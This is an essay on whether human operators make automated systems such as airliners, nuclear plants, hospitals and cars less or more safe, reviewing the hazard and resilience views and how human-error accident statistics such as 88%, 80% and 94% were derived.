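# Human operators as a hazard and as a source of resilience in automated systems

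## The two views of the human operator

Most automated systems still have human operators, the people who run or supervise a system while it works. Airliners fly long stretches on autopilot with pilots in the cockpit, and a nuclear plant that can shut itself down also has a crew in its control room. Drivers, controllers and people who review a program's output are operators too. Designers and safety researchers have disagreed since at least the 1940s about how operators affect safety. On the hazard view, operator error is the main risk, and a good design leaves as little room for it as possible, if necessary by removing the operator. On the resilience view, no design covers everything that will happen, and operators' adjustments are a main reason that imperfect systems stay safe.

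A single pilot can supply evidence for both views. In the 1940s, an American practising night landings in a B-29 bomber misread his altimeter by 1,000 feet. He flew the landing circuit 1,000 feet too low and, with his wheels and flaps already down, hit an open field short of the runway. The aircraft bounced, but he kept it flying and landed safely with a ruined nose wheel. A man from the same bomb group told the story to two psychologists, who published it in the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947). He credited the safe landing to expert piloting. If a barn had been in the way, the same mistake would have caused a crash attributed to pilot error. A pilot's effect on safety is harder to judge over a whole career, because a pilot who causes one accident may also have prevented another, which would leave no wreckage.

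### Pilot error and the cockpit

The psychologists were Paul Fitts and Richard Jones of the Aero Medical Laboratory at Wright Field in Ohio. The altimeter story comes from one of two companion studies they reported in 1947; the other examined 460 errors in using aircraft controls. Walsh (2022), in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, quotes their account of how responsibility was then divided, with engineers responsible for equipment failures and the officers in charge of selection and training responsible for pilots' mistakes. Fitts and Jones proposed instead that a great many accidents result from the design of equipment and its placement in the cockpit.

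Half of the control errors consisted of working the wrong control, and one error in eight was a confusion of the flaps with the wheels, according to a newspaper report of the time. The newspaper ran it under the headline *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, so its readers got the hazard view from data that Fitts and Jones had gathered to question it. (The article did go on to recommend standard cockpits, along with more training.)

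The study of instruments drew on 270 errors, collected through interviews and written forms. Thirty-six pilots described misreadings of the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet, and most of those who misread it believed they were higher than they were. The usual altimeter showed height with three pointers on one small dial. First pilots had made 125 of the 270 errors and cadets 48, so beginners were not the main source.

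This evidence is limited because Fitts and Jones assumed from the start that design caused many "pilot errors", relied on what pilots remembered and chose to tell, and had no count of how often pilots read the dial correctly. The wartime work of Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at the same laboratory, is better evidence. Well-trained B-17 pilots kept retracting the landing gear after touchdown when they meant to retract the flaps. The two controls were side by side and felt nearly identical. On the C-47 transport, the controls were further apart and worked differently, and pilots did not make the mistake. Chapanis fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever, and according to Walsh, the confusion almost disappeared.

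Designers could draw two lessons from this. One was to build cockpits that fit people. The other was that if good pilots err this reliably, less should depend on them. Much of the later case for automation rests on this second argument, which is still in use. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) note in the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* that the link between human error and up to 80% of accidents has been used to justify plans for an aviation system with few or no human operators.

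### Error as cause, error as symptom

In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, Dekker traces what he calls the "new view" of human error back to Fitts and Jones. In the "old view", error is the cause of accidents. It holds that the system is basically safe, that unreliable people are the chief threat to it, and that progress means protecting the system from them through selection, procedures, training, discipline and automation. In the new view, error is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system. Organisations pursue conflicting goals, so safety is not built in, and the people doing the work have to create it as they go.

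Dekker's example is ValuJet flight 592, which crashed after take-off from Miami, killing 110 people. Oxygen generators had caught fire in the forward hold, where a contractor's employees had loaded them without the caps that cover the firing pins. Prosecutors charged employees, and the editor of an aviation weekly approved, arguing that people should have some fear of prosecution if they do their jobs badly. Dekker points out that the work card told mechanics to cap any generator that had not been "expended", while the generators they were removing had "expired", and that many of the mechanics were Spanish speakers. There were also no caps available in Miami, so even a more conscientious mechanic could not have fitted them.

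James Reason, a psychologist at Manchester, had made much the same distinction for doctors in *Human error* (2000). People who take the "person approach" attribute unsafe acts to carelessness or inattention and respond with posters, retraining and blame. Those who take the "system approach" expect errors and ask why the defences failed. Reason compares these defences, which include alarms, operators and procedures, to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that open and close, and harm gets through when the holes line up. Some holes are "active failures", the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system. Others are "latent conditions", such as understaffing or an untrustworthy alarm, which designers and managers may have created years earlier.

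The system approach does not establish that operators are an asset. A designer can fully accept it, agree that nobody is to blame, and still conclude that fewer people should work where the errors happen. Whether error is a cause or a symptom is a separate question from whether operators do more good than harm, but writers on both sides tend to treat them as one question.

Reason's *The Human Contribution* (2008) contrasts the "human as hazard", whose unsafe acts play a part in most catastrophic breakdowns, with the "human as hero", whose adaptations rescue troubled systems. The chapter *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* describes a paradox. Managers see human variability as unreliability and suppress it with procedures and automation, which weakens the small, timely corrections that were holding an imperfect system together. Reason borrows the organisational theorist Karl Weick's description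 of reliability as "a dynamic non-event". It is dynamic because people keep adjusting, and a non-event because nobody notices when the adjustments work.

That chapter can also be cited in support of the hazard view. It describes how an 18-year-old leukaemia patient in Nottingham died after two junior doctors injected a drug into his spine instead of a vein. The supervising doctor, three days into the post, read out the patient's name, the drug and the dose from the syringe, but not the route. Many earlier safeguards had already failed, as the system approach would predict, but the last safeguard was a person, who also failed.

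Nor do the heroes make an easy argument for keeping operators. An Air Canada Boeing 767 once ran out of fuel after a loading miscalculation, and its crew glided it to a disused military airfield at Gimli. The captain was a skilled glider pilot and the copilot had flown from that very field. AeroSafety World's *Personal Qualities Make the 'System' Work* (2009), a review of the book, quotes Reason's own opinion that the odds of such a pairing were "almost infinitesimally small". A designer can hardly count on that. (Reason's answer is that organisations have to select and train people for such recoveries.)

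### Safety-I and Safety-II

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), which is about hospitals, gives the most systematic statement of the resilience view. It defines Safety-I as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong. Managers who think this way look for the part that failed, then remove the cause or put up a barrier. They treat a part as either working or broken. They see people mainly as a liability, because people are the most variable part, and they try to constrain that variability. The engineer Nancy Leveson disputes that safety engineers work like this.

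Safety-II is the system's ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. In this view, people are a resource because they vary how they work to suit conditions that the procedures don't cover. The white paper distinguishes "work-as-imagined", the job as managers and procedures describe it, from "work-as-done", the job as people actually do it. For example, an emergency doctor who read and applied a fifty-page guideline for every patient with a headache would have almost no time left to treat anyone, so she takes sensible shortcuts that usually work.

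Those who see operators as a source of resilience also argue that when a task fails once in 10,000 times, safety managers study only the failure and not the 9,999 successes. This is a fair criticism of where research effort goes, but it does not show that operators produced the successes. On many of those occasions nothing happened that needed an operator, and on some the machine may have prevented a failure.

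The slogans of the resilience view also go further than its theory. Hollnagel and colleagues write that "humans are therefore no longer a liability", yet a few lines later they trace good and bad outcomes alike to the variability of everyday performance. If the same habit of adjusting produces both, how much it produces of each has to be measured, and could differ between industries. They partly concede this when they list aviation among the well-engineered systems in which the need for adjustment is small. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, the European air traffic organisation's version of the white paper, says instead that performance in air traffic management must be variable. So the resilience view may be right about an emergency ward but much weaker about a routine flight, or about some parts of a flight.

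### What resilience consists of

*RAG*, a chapter on measuring resilience, defines resilience as a system's ability to adjust its functioning before, during or after a change or disturbance, so that it can keep doing what it has to do. A disturbance here is a fault or condition that the design does not handle on its own. The chapter divides resilience into four abilities, and hospital work offers an example of each.

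Anticipating means thinking about what might happen later, beyond what is visible now. A heart surgeon learned from a scan that a newborn had a rare arterial pattern he had never managed to repair, so he asked a colleague with a good record in such cases to operate, and the operation succeeded. Monitoring means watching the system and its surroundings for signs of trouble in the near future. In another operation on a newborn, a scrub nurse counted the swabs and kept telling the team that one was missing.

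Responding means acting on what one has found. When the surgeon ignored her warnings for ten minutes, the nurse announced that she would pass him no more instruments. He then had to look for the swab, which was pressing on a coronary artery, and he recovered it in time. Herrera (2018), in *Resilience Engineering and Indicators of Resilience*, describes learning as more than filling databases, because it includes the stories people share about what makes the system work. Britain's National Patient Safety Agency built training around such stories from 2005. Nurses read short accounts of incidents and discussed times when they had stepped in to prevent harm.

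The first three cases, from Reason's chapter on mindfulness, are less one-sided than they look. A member of the team had left the swab in the baby. Jane Carthey, who observed these operations, acknowledged that the surgeon who stood aside might have succeeded if he had gone ahead.

The definition also applies to a system and does not require a person to supply the four abilities. An automatic shutdown system, for example, monitors a reactor and responds. The resilience view adds an empirical claim, that people make adjustments that designers did not foresee and machines would not make. This claim is difficult to test against safety records, because *RAG* describes resilience as something a system does, which cannot be measured by counting accidents.

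### With the operator or without

Few advocates of Safety-II want to abandon Safety-I. Hollnagel and colleagues call the two complementary and accept that the older methods can still handle most adverse events. At NASA, Holbrook and colleagues recommend defining safety by both the presence of desired behaviour and the absence of undesired behaviour. *Safety II White Paper*, written by Coville, Guruswamy and colleagues for the American research organisation MITRE, presents Safety-II as an addition to what the US aviation regulator already does. Advocates have good reason to keep Safety-I. The Flight Safety Foundation credits it with huge success in reducing risk and points to the steep fall in airline accident rates since the start of the jet era.

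An airline can study both its failures and its successes, so the two views are reasonably compatible as advice on what to study. They conflict when somebody has to decide whether a cockpit will have a second pilot, or any pilot. Praise for operators does little to settle that decision. A NASA team wrote in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) that the safety record of US airlines is a testament to their pilots. But ALPA, the pilots' union, has an interest in that conclusion, and controllers, mechanics and a great deal of automation also helped to produce the record.

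Whether to remove operators depends on whether the system would be safer with them or with the particular machine that would replace them. Removing operators prevents the accidents they cause, and may also prevent some that they would have failed to stop. But the machine will fail to handle some disturbances that operators would have dealt with, and it may cause accidents of its own. Investigators can count the accidents that operators cause, within limits. The disturbances that operators deal with are harder to count, because most end in an ordinary landing that nobody writes up. There is also no record of the machine's performance until somebody builds and runs it.

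## The theoretical arguments for removing and for keeping the operator

The case for removing operators begins with human limits. People tire and their attention lapses. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People also solve problems less well under time pressure, which emergencies usually bring. Two operators may respond differently to the same alarm, and the same operator may respond differently on different days.

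Machines perform a task the same way each time. Bainbridge accepts that if a designer can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person, using more information and more exact criteria. Some failures, including some in pressurised-water reactors, develop within seconds, and only an automatic response is quick enough.

The last step in the argument is that removing a person from a task removes that person's errors. Safety engineers generally prefer eliminating a hazard to making it rarer, and prefer making it rarer to limiting the damage afterwards. Leveson's 2026 paper on healthcare, *Safety-III*, gives the example of hospital tubing. Staff can wrongly connect the tubes that carry medication, oxygen and nutrition. A policy will make the mistake less common, but tubes that don't fit each other make it impossible. Designers who want to automate a whole job apply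 the same reasoning to the operator.

Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), in *Variability*, add two arguments that are more about organisations than individuals. The first is that tolerated deviations spread. A company that puts off repainting a white storage tank may find years later that everyone has got used to a brown one. The second is that managers who trust operators to cope put less effort into preventing trouble. A society that can rebuild a highway bridge after it collapses is resilient in that sense, but the ability to rebuild doesn't make the bridge safe.

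Ale and colleagues don't conclude that operators should be removed. They point out that workers in industrial disputes can disrupt a business just by following every regulation to the letter, so the everyday bending of rules must do some good. They also ask why anyone would assume that the designer is infallible and the operator is not. Removing the operator prevents the operator's errors, but other people still design, program and maintain the machine.

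### What designers leave for the operator

Bainbridge sees two ironies in a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to eliminate them. The first is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. It is unclear how major a source they are. She writes that people who have collected the figures are reluctant to publish them, because some types of error are easier to report than others and there may be disagreement about where an error originated.

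The second irony is that the designer leaves the operator the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator often has little support for doing them. The job is now mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

People are bad at this kind of watching, so designers add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Managers may make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. An operator also can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer was installed because it decides faster and better than people do.

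Taking over manual control is harder still. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now control the plant like a beginner. Operators who control a plant by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing, but someone responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. Something has probably also gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

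The automation may even have hidden the problem. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) describes accidents and incidents in which an autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could, leaving the pilots too little time to diagnose the fault and react.

Bainbridge's argument partly supports the hazard view, because she gives good reasons to expect people to recover badly when automation fails. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she thinks the system should do it automatically. An aircraft can't be shut down in flight, so for systems like that she recommends practice, either with a short period of manual control in each shift or in a simulator. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work. Designers can automate far more now than when she wrote in 1983, but her argument still applies to the tasks they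 leave to people.

### Variability as a safeguard

Reason's paradox is that managers who suppress human variability also suppress the corrections that keep imperfect systems safe. It answers the argument that machines repeat actions consistently, since repeating an action is only useful if somebody knew in advance that it would be the right one. *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* draws here on Weick and his colleagues, who tried to explain how some organisations deal so well with unexpected events. An ordinary efficient organisation keeps its activities stable, while its members' understanding of what is going on varies. Weick's group argued that people in highly reliable organisations instead change what they do as conditions change, but always stay alert to unpleasant surprises.

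Reason's evidence here is the heroic recoveries described elsewhere in his book. They show that variability has sometimes saved a system, but he picked them because they ended well, so they can't show how often the same freedom to improvise ends badly. Leveson reports, by contrast, that organisations which followed the principles of high reliability "religiously" had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, and she cites the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Her evidence is also a selection of cases, all of them disasters.

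*How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998), a short treatise by a doctor, gives operators two roles: producing the system's output and defending the system against failure. Outsiders emphasise production while things go well and defence after an accident, but operators are always doing both. Every action they take is a gamble because its outcome is uncertain. People tend to see the gamble as a blunder if an accident follows, and few notice it if the action succeeds.

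According to Cook, operators defend a system by rearranging it so that its vulnerable parts are less exposed, and by concentrating scarce resources where they expect high demand. They also keep open ways to retreat or recover, and watch for early changes in performance so that they can cut production in time. He writes that designed safeguards block most developing failures, and that operators usually block the ones that get through. If so, operators mainly deal with cases that the design has missed, which are presumably harder than average. But the treatise contains no counts, so "usually" could mean 60% or 99%.

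The dual role can also be a reason to remove operators, because someone responsible for both output and safety may trade one for the other. Leveson cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who suggested that people seeking efficiency drift towards the boundary of safe behaviour and don't know where it is until they have crossed it. Automating the work prevents operators from cutting corners to finish early, but a machine's owners can still set it to run closer to the limit.

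Cook also warns that new technology such as automation may get rid of frequent, minor failures but introduce rare, catastrophic ones. By the time the first catastrophic failure happens, the organisation may have made several other changes, which makes it hard to see what the technology contributed.

### Leveson's objection to Safety-II

Leveson, who works at MIT, wants to keep operators but thinks that Safety-II relies on them far too much. In a 2020 paper, she calls it "a giant step backward". She first objects that Hollnagel's Safety-I is a straw man. She writes that in her 40 years in the field, engineers have not seen operators mainly as a liability. They keep people in systems because people can vary what they do. If engineers wanted operators only to follow procedures, they would automate the procedures. They also don't keep people to save money, since airline executives would love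 to replace their expensive pilots. The 2026 paper adds that most attempts to replace people with machines aim to save money and increase efficiency, not to improve safety.

Leveson has a point about the label "Safety-I". Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, observes that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses the term, and that the debate between the two has only one party. But Hollnagel did not invent the view that the operator is a hazard. Bainbridge attributed it to designers in 1983, and Ale and colleagues describe a long engineering tradition of treating the operator as the least reliable part of the system. Leveson herself allows that fully automated cars may be an exception.

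Her more important argument is that operators can't make a system resilient by themselves. She defines resilience as the ability of the whole system to stay within its safety constraints when something unplanned happens. An operator can recover from a disturbance only under three conditions, all of which depend on the design: the operator must know that the system is in a hazardous state, get accurate information about it in time, and have an action available that will help.

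At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, a tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement. The operators were highly trained and tried to respond, but they had lost their instruments along with the power they needed for cooling. (The reactors had already shut down automatically after the earthquake. Leveson writes, incorrectly, that the flood stopped the operators from shutting down the nuclear reaction.) In Warsaw, the software of an Airbus A320 treated the aircraft as still airborne after it had landed, and did not let the pilots use reverse thrust.

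Leveson also thinks, roughly, that relying on operators to adapt becomes an excuse for poor design. If everyone expects operators to cope, an accident looks like their failure. When an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed while approaching Cali, Colombia, the accident report listed the crew's confusion as a cause. The automation was confusing and demanded too much work from the crew, and Leveson thinks the report should have named its flawed design instead. She calls the report's choice shortsighted and says it comes from relying too much on operators to adapt to any situation.

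She is equally sceptical about learning from work that goes right. In one of her cases, a nurse had never given patients a certain drug before surgery. This had done no harm, so an observer would have recorded only successes. The hospital then introduced a new kind of operation for which patients needed the drug. Nobody told the nurse, everyone involved thought somebody else was giving it, and the omission was hard to discover from the electronic record. A patient had a bad outcome, and the same thing happened twice more before anyone investigated it with Leveson's methods.

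Hollnagel has written that constraining variability cannot prevent failures, because it would also affect the outcomes people want. Leveson replies that constraints sometimes do more good than harm. For example, airlines lock cockpit doors to keep attackers out. A Germanwings copilot used the lock to shut out his captain and flew the aircraft into a mountain, but Leveson considers such cases much less likely than the attacks that locked doors prevent.

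### Replies from the resilience side

Hollnagel does not appear to have answered Leveson point by point. In *From Safety to Safely* (2026), he still presents Safety-I as the conventional interpretation of safety, so he has evidently not accepted that it is a straw man. His supporters Provan, Woods and colleagues, in *Safety II professionals*, instead contrast managing safety through centralised control with managing it through guided adaptability. This version is less exposed to Leveson's criticism because an engineer can recognise both approaches without ever having thought of operators as a liability.

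In *safe by design* (2020), a post on his blog Surfing Complexity, Lorin Hochstein contrasts Leveson's position with the resilience view and ends up agreeing with both. He thinks depending on human adaptation is dangerous but inevitable, so engineers should reduce the need for it while building the expertise to adapt well.

How well designers can predict what a system will do remains in dispute. In an appendix, Leveson writes that it is usually possible to predict an engineered system's emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that arises from interactions between its parts. If she is right, designers can prepare for most disturbances, and operators should have little left to improvise. But elsewhere in the paper she comes quite close to the position of the people she is criticising, saying that systems do behave in ways their designers did not anticipate and that designing for the unforeseen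 may not always be possible.

Aven (2022) notes in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* that the literature on all these approaches, including Leveson's, deals with risk only to a limited degree. A reader could agree with nearly everything above and still not know whether a particular system would have fewer accidents without its operator.

### Accidents with and without the operator

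A simple accounting, which none of these writers proposes, shows what one would need to know. Suppose that a system meets d disturbances per million operations, and that each leads to an accident unless someone or something recovers from it. A human operator recovers from a fraction r_h of them, and a machine without an operator from a fraction r_m. The operator also starts e_h accidents per million operations, and the machine starts e_m. The expected number of accidents per million operations is then:

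- with the operator, d(1 − r_h) + e_h
- with the machine alone, d(1 − r_m) + e_m

The first total is smaller, which makes the operator the safer choice, when

d(r_h − r_m) > e_h − e_m

The left side is the number of accidents that the operator would prevent but the machine would not. The right side is the number of extra accidents that the operator starts.

With invented figures of d = 10, r_h = 0.9, r_m = 0.6, e_h = 2 and e_m = 0.5, the operator fails to recover from 1 disturbance, which causes an accident, and starts 2 more, for a total of 3. The machine fails to recover from 4 disturbances and starts 0.5 accidents, for a total of 4.5. Removing the operator would increase accidents by half, even though the operator starts four times as many as the machine. But if engineers raise r_m to 0.8, the machine's total falls to 2.5, and removing the operator would reduce accidents. The two are equally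 safe when r_m is 0.75.

Changing other terms can also change the answer:

| Figures | Accidents with the operator | Accidents with the machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 | 4.5 |
| Better machine (r_m = 0.8) | 3 | 2.5 |
| Operator out of practice (r_h = 0.7) | 5 | 4.5 |
| Half as many disturbances (d = 5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The operator who is out of practice is Bainbridge's worry. Automation that leaves people in place but erodes their skills can make removing them the safer option, without any improvement in the machine. The last row is awkward for anyone who wants both better design and a secure job for the operator. With fewer disturbances there is less to recover from, while the operator starts as many accidents as before. (Better design can also reduce the operator's own errors, as the hospital tubing shows, and that would help the operator's side.)

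Each side's favourite evidence covers only part of this. Supporters of the hazard view cite the share of accidents that investigators attribute to human error. Those figures mix e_h with d(1 − r_h), because an investigator may blame an operator either for starting an accident or for failing to stop one. They also leave out successful recoveries and the machine. Even e_h is hard to isolate, because to know whether a deviation contributes to accidents, an analyst has to know how common it is when nothing goes wrong, which is very difficult to find out. Ale and colleagues call this the denominator problem.

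Supporters of the resilience view cite well-known saves and observations of normal work, which are evidence about d × r_h, the number of recoveries. NASA researchers' estimate that pilots successfully deal with about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident attributed to human error is also evidence about this number. Calculating r_h requires a count of failures as well as recoveries. And a thousand recoveries would be a weak reason to keep the operator if the machine would have managed 999 of them. The errors of designers and the new kinds of catastrophe that Cook expects belong to e_m, which neither Cook nor Bainbridge estimates.

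The accounting is crude because it treats all accidents as equally bad, so a rare catastrophe would need extra weight. It also assumes a choice between an operator with a known r_h and a machine with a known r_m, but most systems combine the two, and the combination can be worse than the operator alone. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

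Designers can seldom measure r_m before they remove the operator, because operators handle the disturbances while they are there. Engineers can test the machine on simulated failures, but only on ones they have thought of. Bainbridge made the same point about training operators, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The argument for keeping operators is mostly about disturbances that nobody foresaw, and simulation cannot measure r_m for those.

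## Accident statistics that attribute most accidents to human error

People who argue for removing operators often cite the percentage of accidents attributed to human error. The best-known figures are 88% for industrial accidents, "up to 80%" for aviation accidents and 94% for American road crashes. All three depend heavily on the rule coders used to choose a cause.

### Heinrich's 88%

H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He attributed 88% of industrial accidents to unsafe acts and 10% to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and he called the other 2% unpreventable. He based these figures on 75,000 cases, with 12,000 chosen at random from insurers' closed claims and the other 63,000 taken from plant owners' records.

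*Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) quotes the coding rule from later editions of Heinrich's book. Heinrich assigned major responsibility for each accident to either a person's unsafe act or a mechanical condition, but never to both. He also advocated stopping at the first proximate and most easily prevented cause. If a worker put a hand into an unguarded press, Heinrich had to choose between the unsafe act and the unsafe machine, even though both were present.

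Pennsylvania's injury statistics could count the same accident under both hazardous conditions and unsafe acts. Among 91,773 cases reported in 1953, hazardous conditions played a part in 92% of the nonfatal injuries and unsafe acts in 93%. In 1960 both figures were above 98%. People could therefore have used the same tables to blame nearly all accidents on either machinery or workers.

Manuele, a safety engineer, also doubts that Heinrich's records could support any figure, since insurance claims rarely give causes. Nobody can check, because the data are lost, and a posthumous fifth edition had to rely on the earlier editions alone. But Manuele's alternative is not much better founded. He endorses a rule that 85% of problems lie in the system and 15% with the worker. He says his reading of more than 1,700 incident reports supports this rule, but also that about 80% of those reports had inadequate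 information about causes.

Heinrich wrote that employers bear the chief burden of preventing accidents, but he thought they should direct their efforts at "man failure", mainly through supervision and applied psychology.

### The 80% in aviation

The aviation figure is a range from several studies, and people tend to quote its upper end. Wiegmann and Shappell (2001), in *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, cite three earlier papers for the claim that human error is implicated in 70% to 80% of civil and military accidents. Five years later, they and their colleagues gave the range as 60% to 80% and specified that these accidents were due "at least in part" to human error. That range would include an accident to which ice, a faulty instrument and a pilot's mistake all contributed.

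The later study, for the US Federal Aviation Administration, shows in detail how researchers arrive at such a number. It used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which turns Reason's Swiss cheese model into 19 categories on four levels. The US Navy and Marine Corps introduced the original version in 1997.

The lowest level is the unsafe acts of operators. A skill-based error is a slip in something a pilot does almost automatically, such as scanning the instruments. A decision error is a plan carried out as intended but wrong for the situation. A perceptual error is a misjudgement of something like height or distance, often because it is dark or cloudy. A violation is a deliberate breach of the rules. The next level is conditions that make unsafe acts more likely, including fatigue, bad weather, poor coordination within the crew and badly designed controls. The third level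 is failures of supervision, such as inadequate training, and the top level is organisational influences, such as missing procedures or cuts to the safety budget.

Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues (2006), in *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents*, applied the system to US accidents from 1990 to 2002. They used final reports by the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent federal agency that investigates accidents, and left out sabotage, suicide, crime and undetermined causes. Of 1,516 accidents, 1,020 involved an error by the crew or a supervisor. (The study gives this as 68%, but it works out at 67%.)

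The share was 75% for commuter flights, including air taxis, and 45% for airlines. Anyone who cites 80% as a reason to remove pilots from airliners is using almost twice the figure this study found for airlines.

Six flight instructors coded the accidents after about 16 hours of training. Two of them classified each accident independently and then settled any differences. They agreed more than 85% of the time, and human factors specialists changed less than 5% of their classifications. This is good evidence that the categories are usable. But the instructors could classify only the causes that the Safety Board had named, so the results leave out any cause that the Board's investigators missed.

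The percentages below are only of the 1,020 accidents with a crew or supervisory error. They add up to more than 100% because most accidents had several causes.

| Factor in the accident | Airline (181 accidents) | Commuter (839 accidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based error | 42.5% | 59.5% |
| Decision error | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Violation | 17.1% | 24.4% |
| Perceptual error | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| Weather, darkness and other physical conditions | 37.0% | 62.6% |
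| Poor crew coordination | 18.8% | 8.9% |
| Organisation's procedures and oversight | 11.6% | 3.5% |
| Inadequate supervision | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Equipment, displays and automation | 6.1% | 0.5% |

The low figures for management and equipment may reflect how the accidents were investigated as much as what caused them. Shappell and colleagues raise this possibility, citing a study of 48 Indian civil aviation accidents that used the same system and found organisational influences in 52%. Indian operators may have been worse managed, or Indian investigators may have looked harder at management. The figure in the last row is also suspiciously low given what Fitts, Jones and Chapanis found in wartime cockpits. Wiegmann and Shappell point out that investigators can examine a broken part with metallurgical tests, whereas evidence about human error is "qualitative and elusive". That makes it harder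 to find out why a pilot made a mistake, so it is easier to record the mistake and stop there.

Some of the findings support the hazard view. Among the commuter accidents, the odds that a violation played a part were about three times as high in fatal accidents as in non-fatal ones. The most common violation in the fatal accidents was deliberately flying into cloud or poor visibility while operating under the rules for flying by sight. An automated aircraft designed not to do this would presumably have avoided many of those crashes.

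### Shares and rates

The share of accidents that involve human error and the rate of such accidents can move in opposite directions. Suppose that for every million flights there are 10 accidents from mechanical failure alone and 10 that involve human error. Engineers then reduce the mechanical accidents to 1, while better training and cockpits reduce the others to 4. Human error is now involved in 80% of accidents, up from 50%, even though the rate of accidents involving it has fallen by 60%.

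In aviation, Wiegmann and Shappell report that accidents due solely to mechanical failure fell markedly over 40 years, while accidents involving human error fell much more slowly. They conclude that work on human error has been less effective than work on machinery. That conclusion is reasonable given the two trends, and it fairly supports the view of operators as a hazard. But the 80% share of accidents attributed to human error is partly a result of better engines and airframes, and it would probably have kept rising for a while even if pilots had been improving steadily.

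The share also doesn't measure how well people do a task, because it leaves out how often they do it. The American road survey behind the 94% figure assigned the "critical reason" to drivers in about 2 million crashes over two and a half years. Americans were driving roughly 3 trillion miles a year at the time, or about 3.7 million miles for each such crash. The survey left out many minor crashes and all crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., so the rate for all crashes is higher. If crashes from every cause had been ten times rarer, the share would still have been 94%.

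### The 94% of road crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, ran this survey from July 2005 to December 2007. Its researchers listened to police and ambulance radio and tried to reach each crash before anyone cleared it. They interviewed drivers and witnesses and examined the vehicles and the road. A crash qualified only if, among other things, an ambulance had been sent and at least one car or other light vehicle had to be towed. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) summarizes the results in two pages, using 5,470 crashes weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide.

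For each crash, the researchers identified the event that made it unavoidable, such as a car leaving its lane. They recorded the "critical reason", the immediate reason for that event and often the last failure in the causal chain. They normally chose one per crash, and assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%. They could not determine it in the other 2%.

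Investigators who look for the last failure before a crash will tend to find one by the driver, who is usually steering or braking until the end. NHTSA's full report to Congress, *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), includes examples. In one, a woman in a pickup truck accelerated to pass a minivan in heavy rain, felt the rear of the truck slip, and hit a concrete barrier and then the minivan. Her rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left. NHTSA uses the case to illustrate vehicle deficiency, but the critical reason recorded was that she drove too fast for the conditions, so the crash counts towards the driver's share. Another driver turned left across the path of a car that she could not see properly because of headlight glare. Glare was on the list of environmental reasons, but the researcher chose her misjudgement of the gap as the critical reason.

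Under this rule, researchers did not always assign the critical reason to the driver. One researcher assigned it to the road after a woman drove past a stop sign completely covered by leaves and branches.

The researchers also listed other factors that were present, without judging whether they had contributed. About 16% of the vehicles had at least one road-related factor, most often a wet or slick surface, and about 7% had a defect or other adverse condition. These are shares of vehicles, not crashes, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2% figures, but they suggest that roads and vehicles mattered more often than those figures imply. The figure for vehicles is especially weak because the researchers looked only at what was visible from outside. They could spot a bald tyre but would probably have missed many faults inside the brakes or steering. They also knew that each journey had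 ended in a crash, which makes hindsight bias more likely.

NHTSA acknowledged most of this. Its 2008 report describes the choice of a critical reason as potentially subjective. Its 2015 summary states that the critical reason is not meant as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault, and that the researchers did not intend to blame the driver in any of the 94%.

Treat, Tumbas and colleagues (1979) used a different rule and got almost the same human share in *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents*, an older study of crashes in Monroe County, Indiana. They collected police reports, sent technicians to 2,258 accidents and had a team of specialists examine 420 in depth. Human factors were probable causes in 93% of accidents, environmental factors in 34% and vehicle factors in 13%.

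David Shinar, one of the Indiana researchers, later complained that people often cited the study for the wrong reason. Green, in *Accident Statistics on Driver Error*, quotes Shinar's explanation that the study identified accidents that different behaviour would have prevented, without claiming that the behaviour caused them. More than one factor can meet that test in the same crash, which is why the three figures add up to 140%. By the same test, a different road or different conditions would have prevented about a third of the accidents. The two studies nearly agree about drivers, but the environment's share is 34% in the Indiana study and 2% in the other. So a highway department can't tell from a very high figure for human error how many accidents it could prevent without changing drivers.

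### How the 94% became a case for self-driving cars

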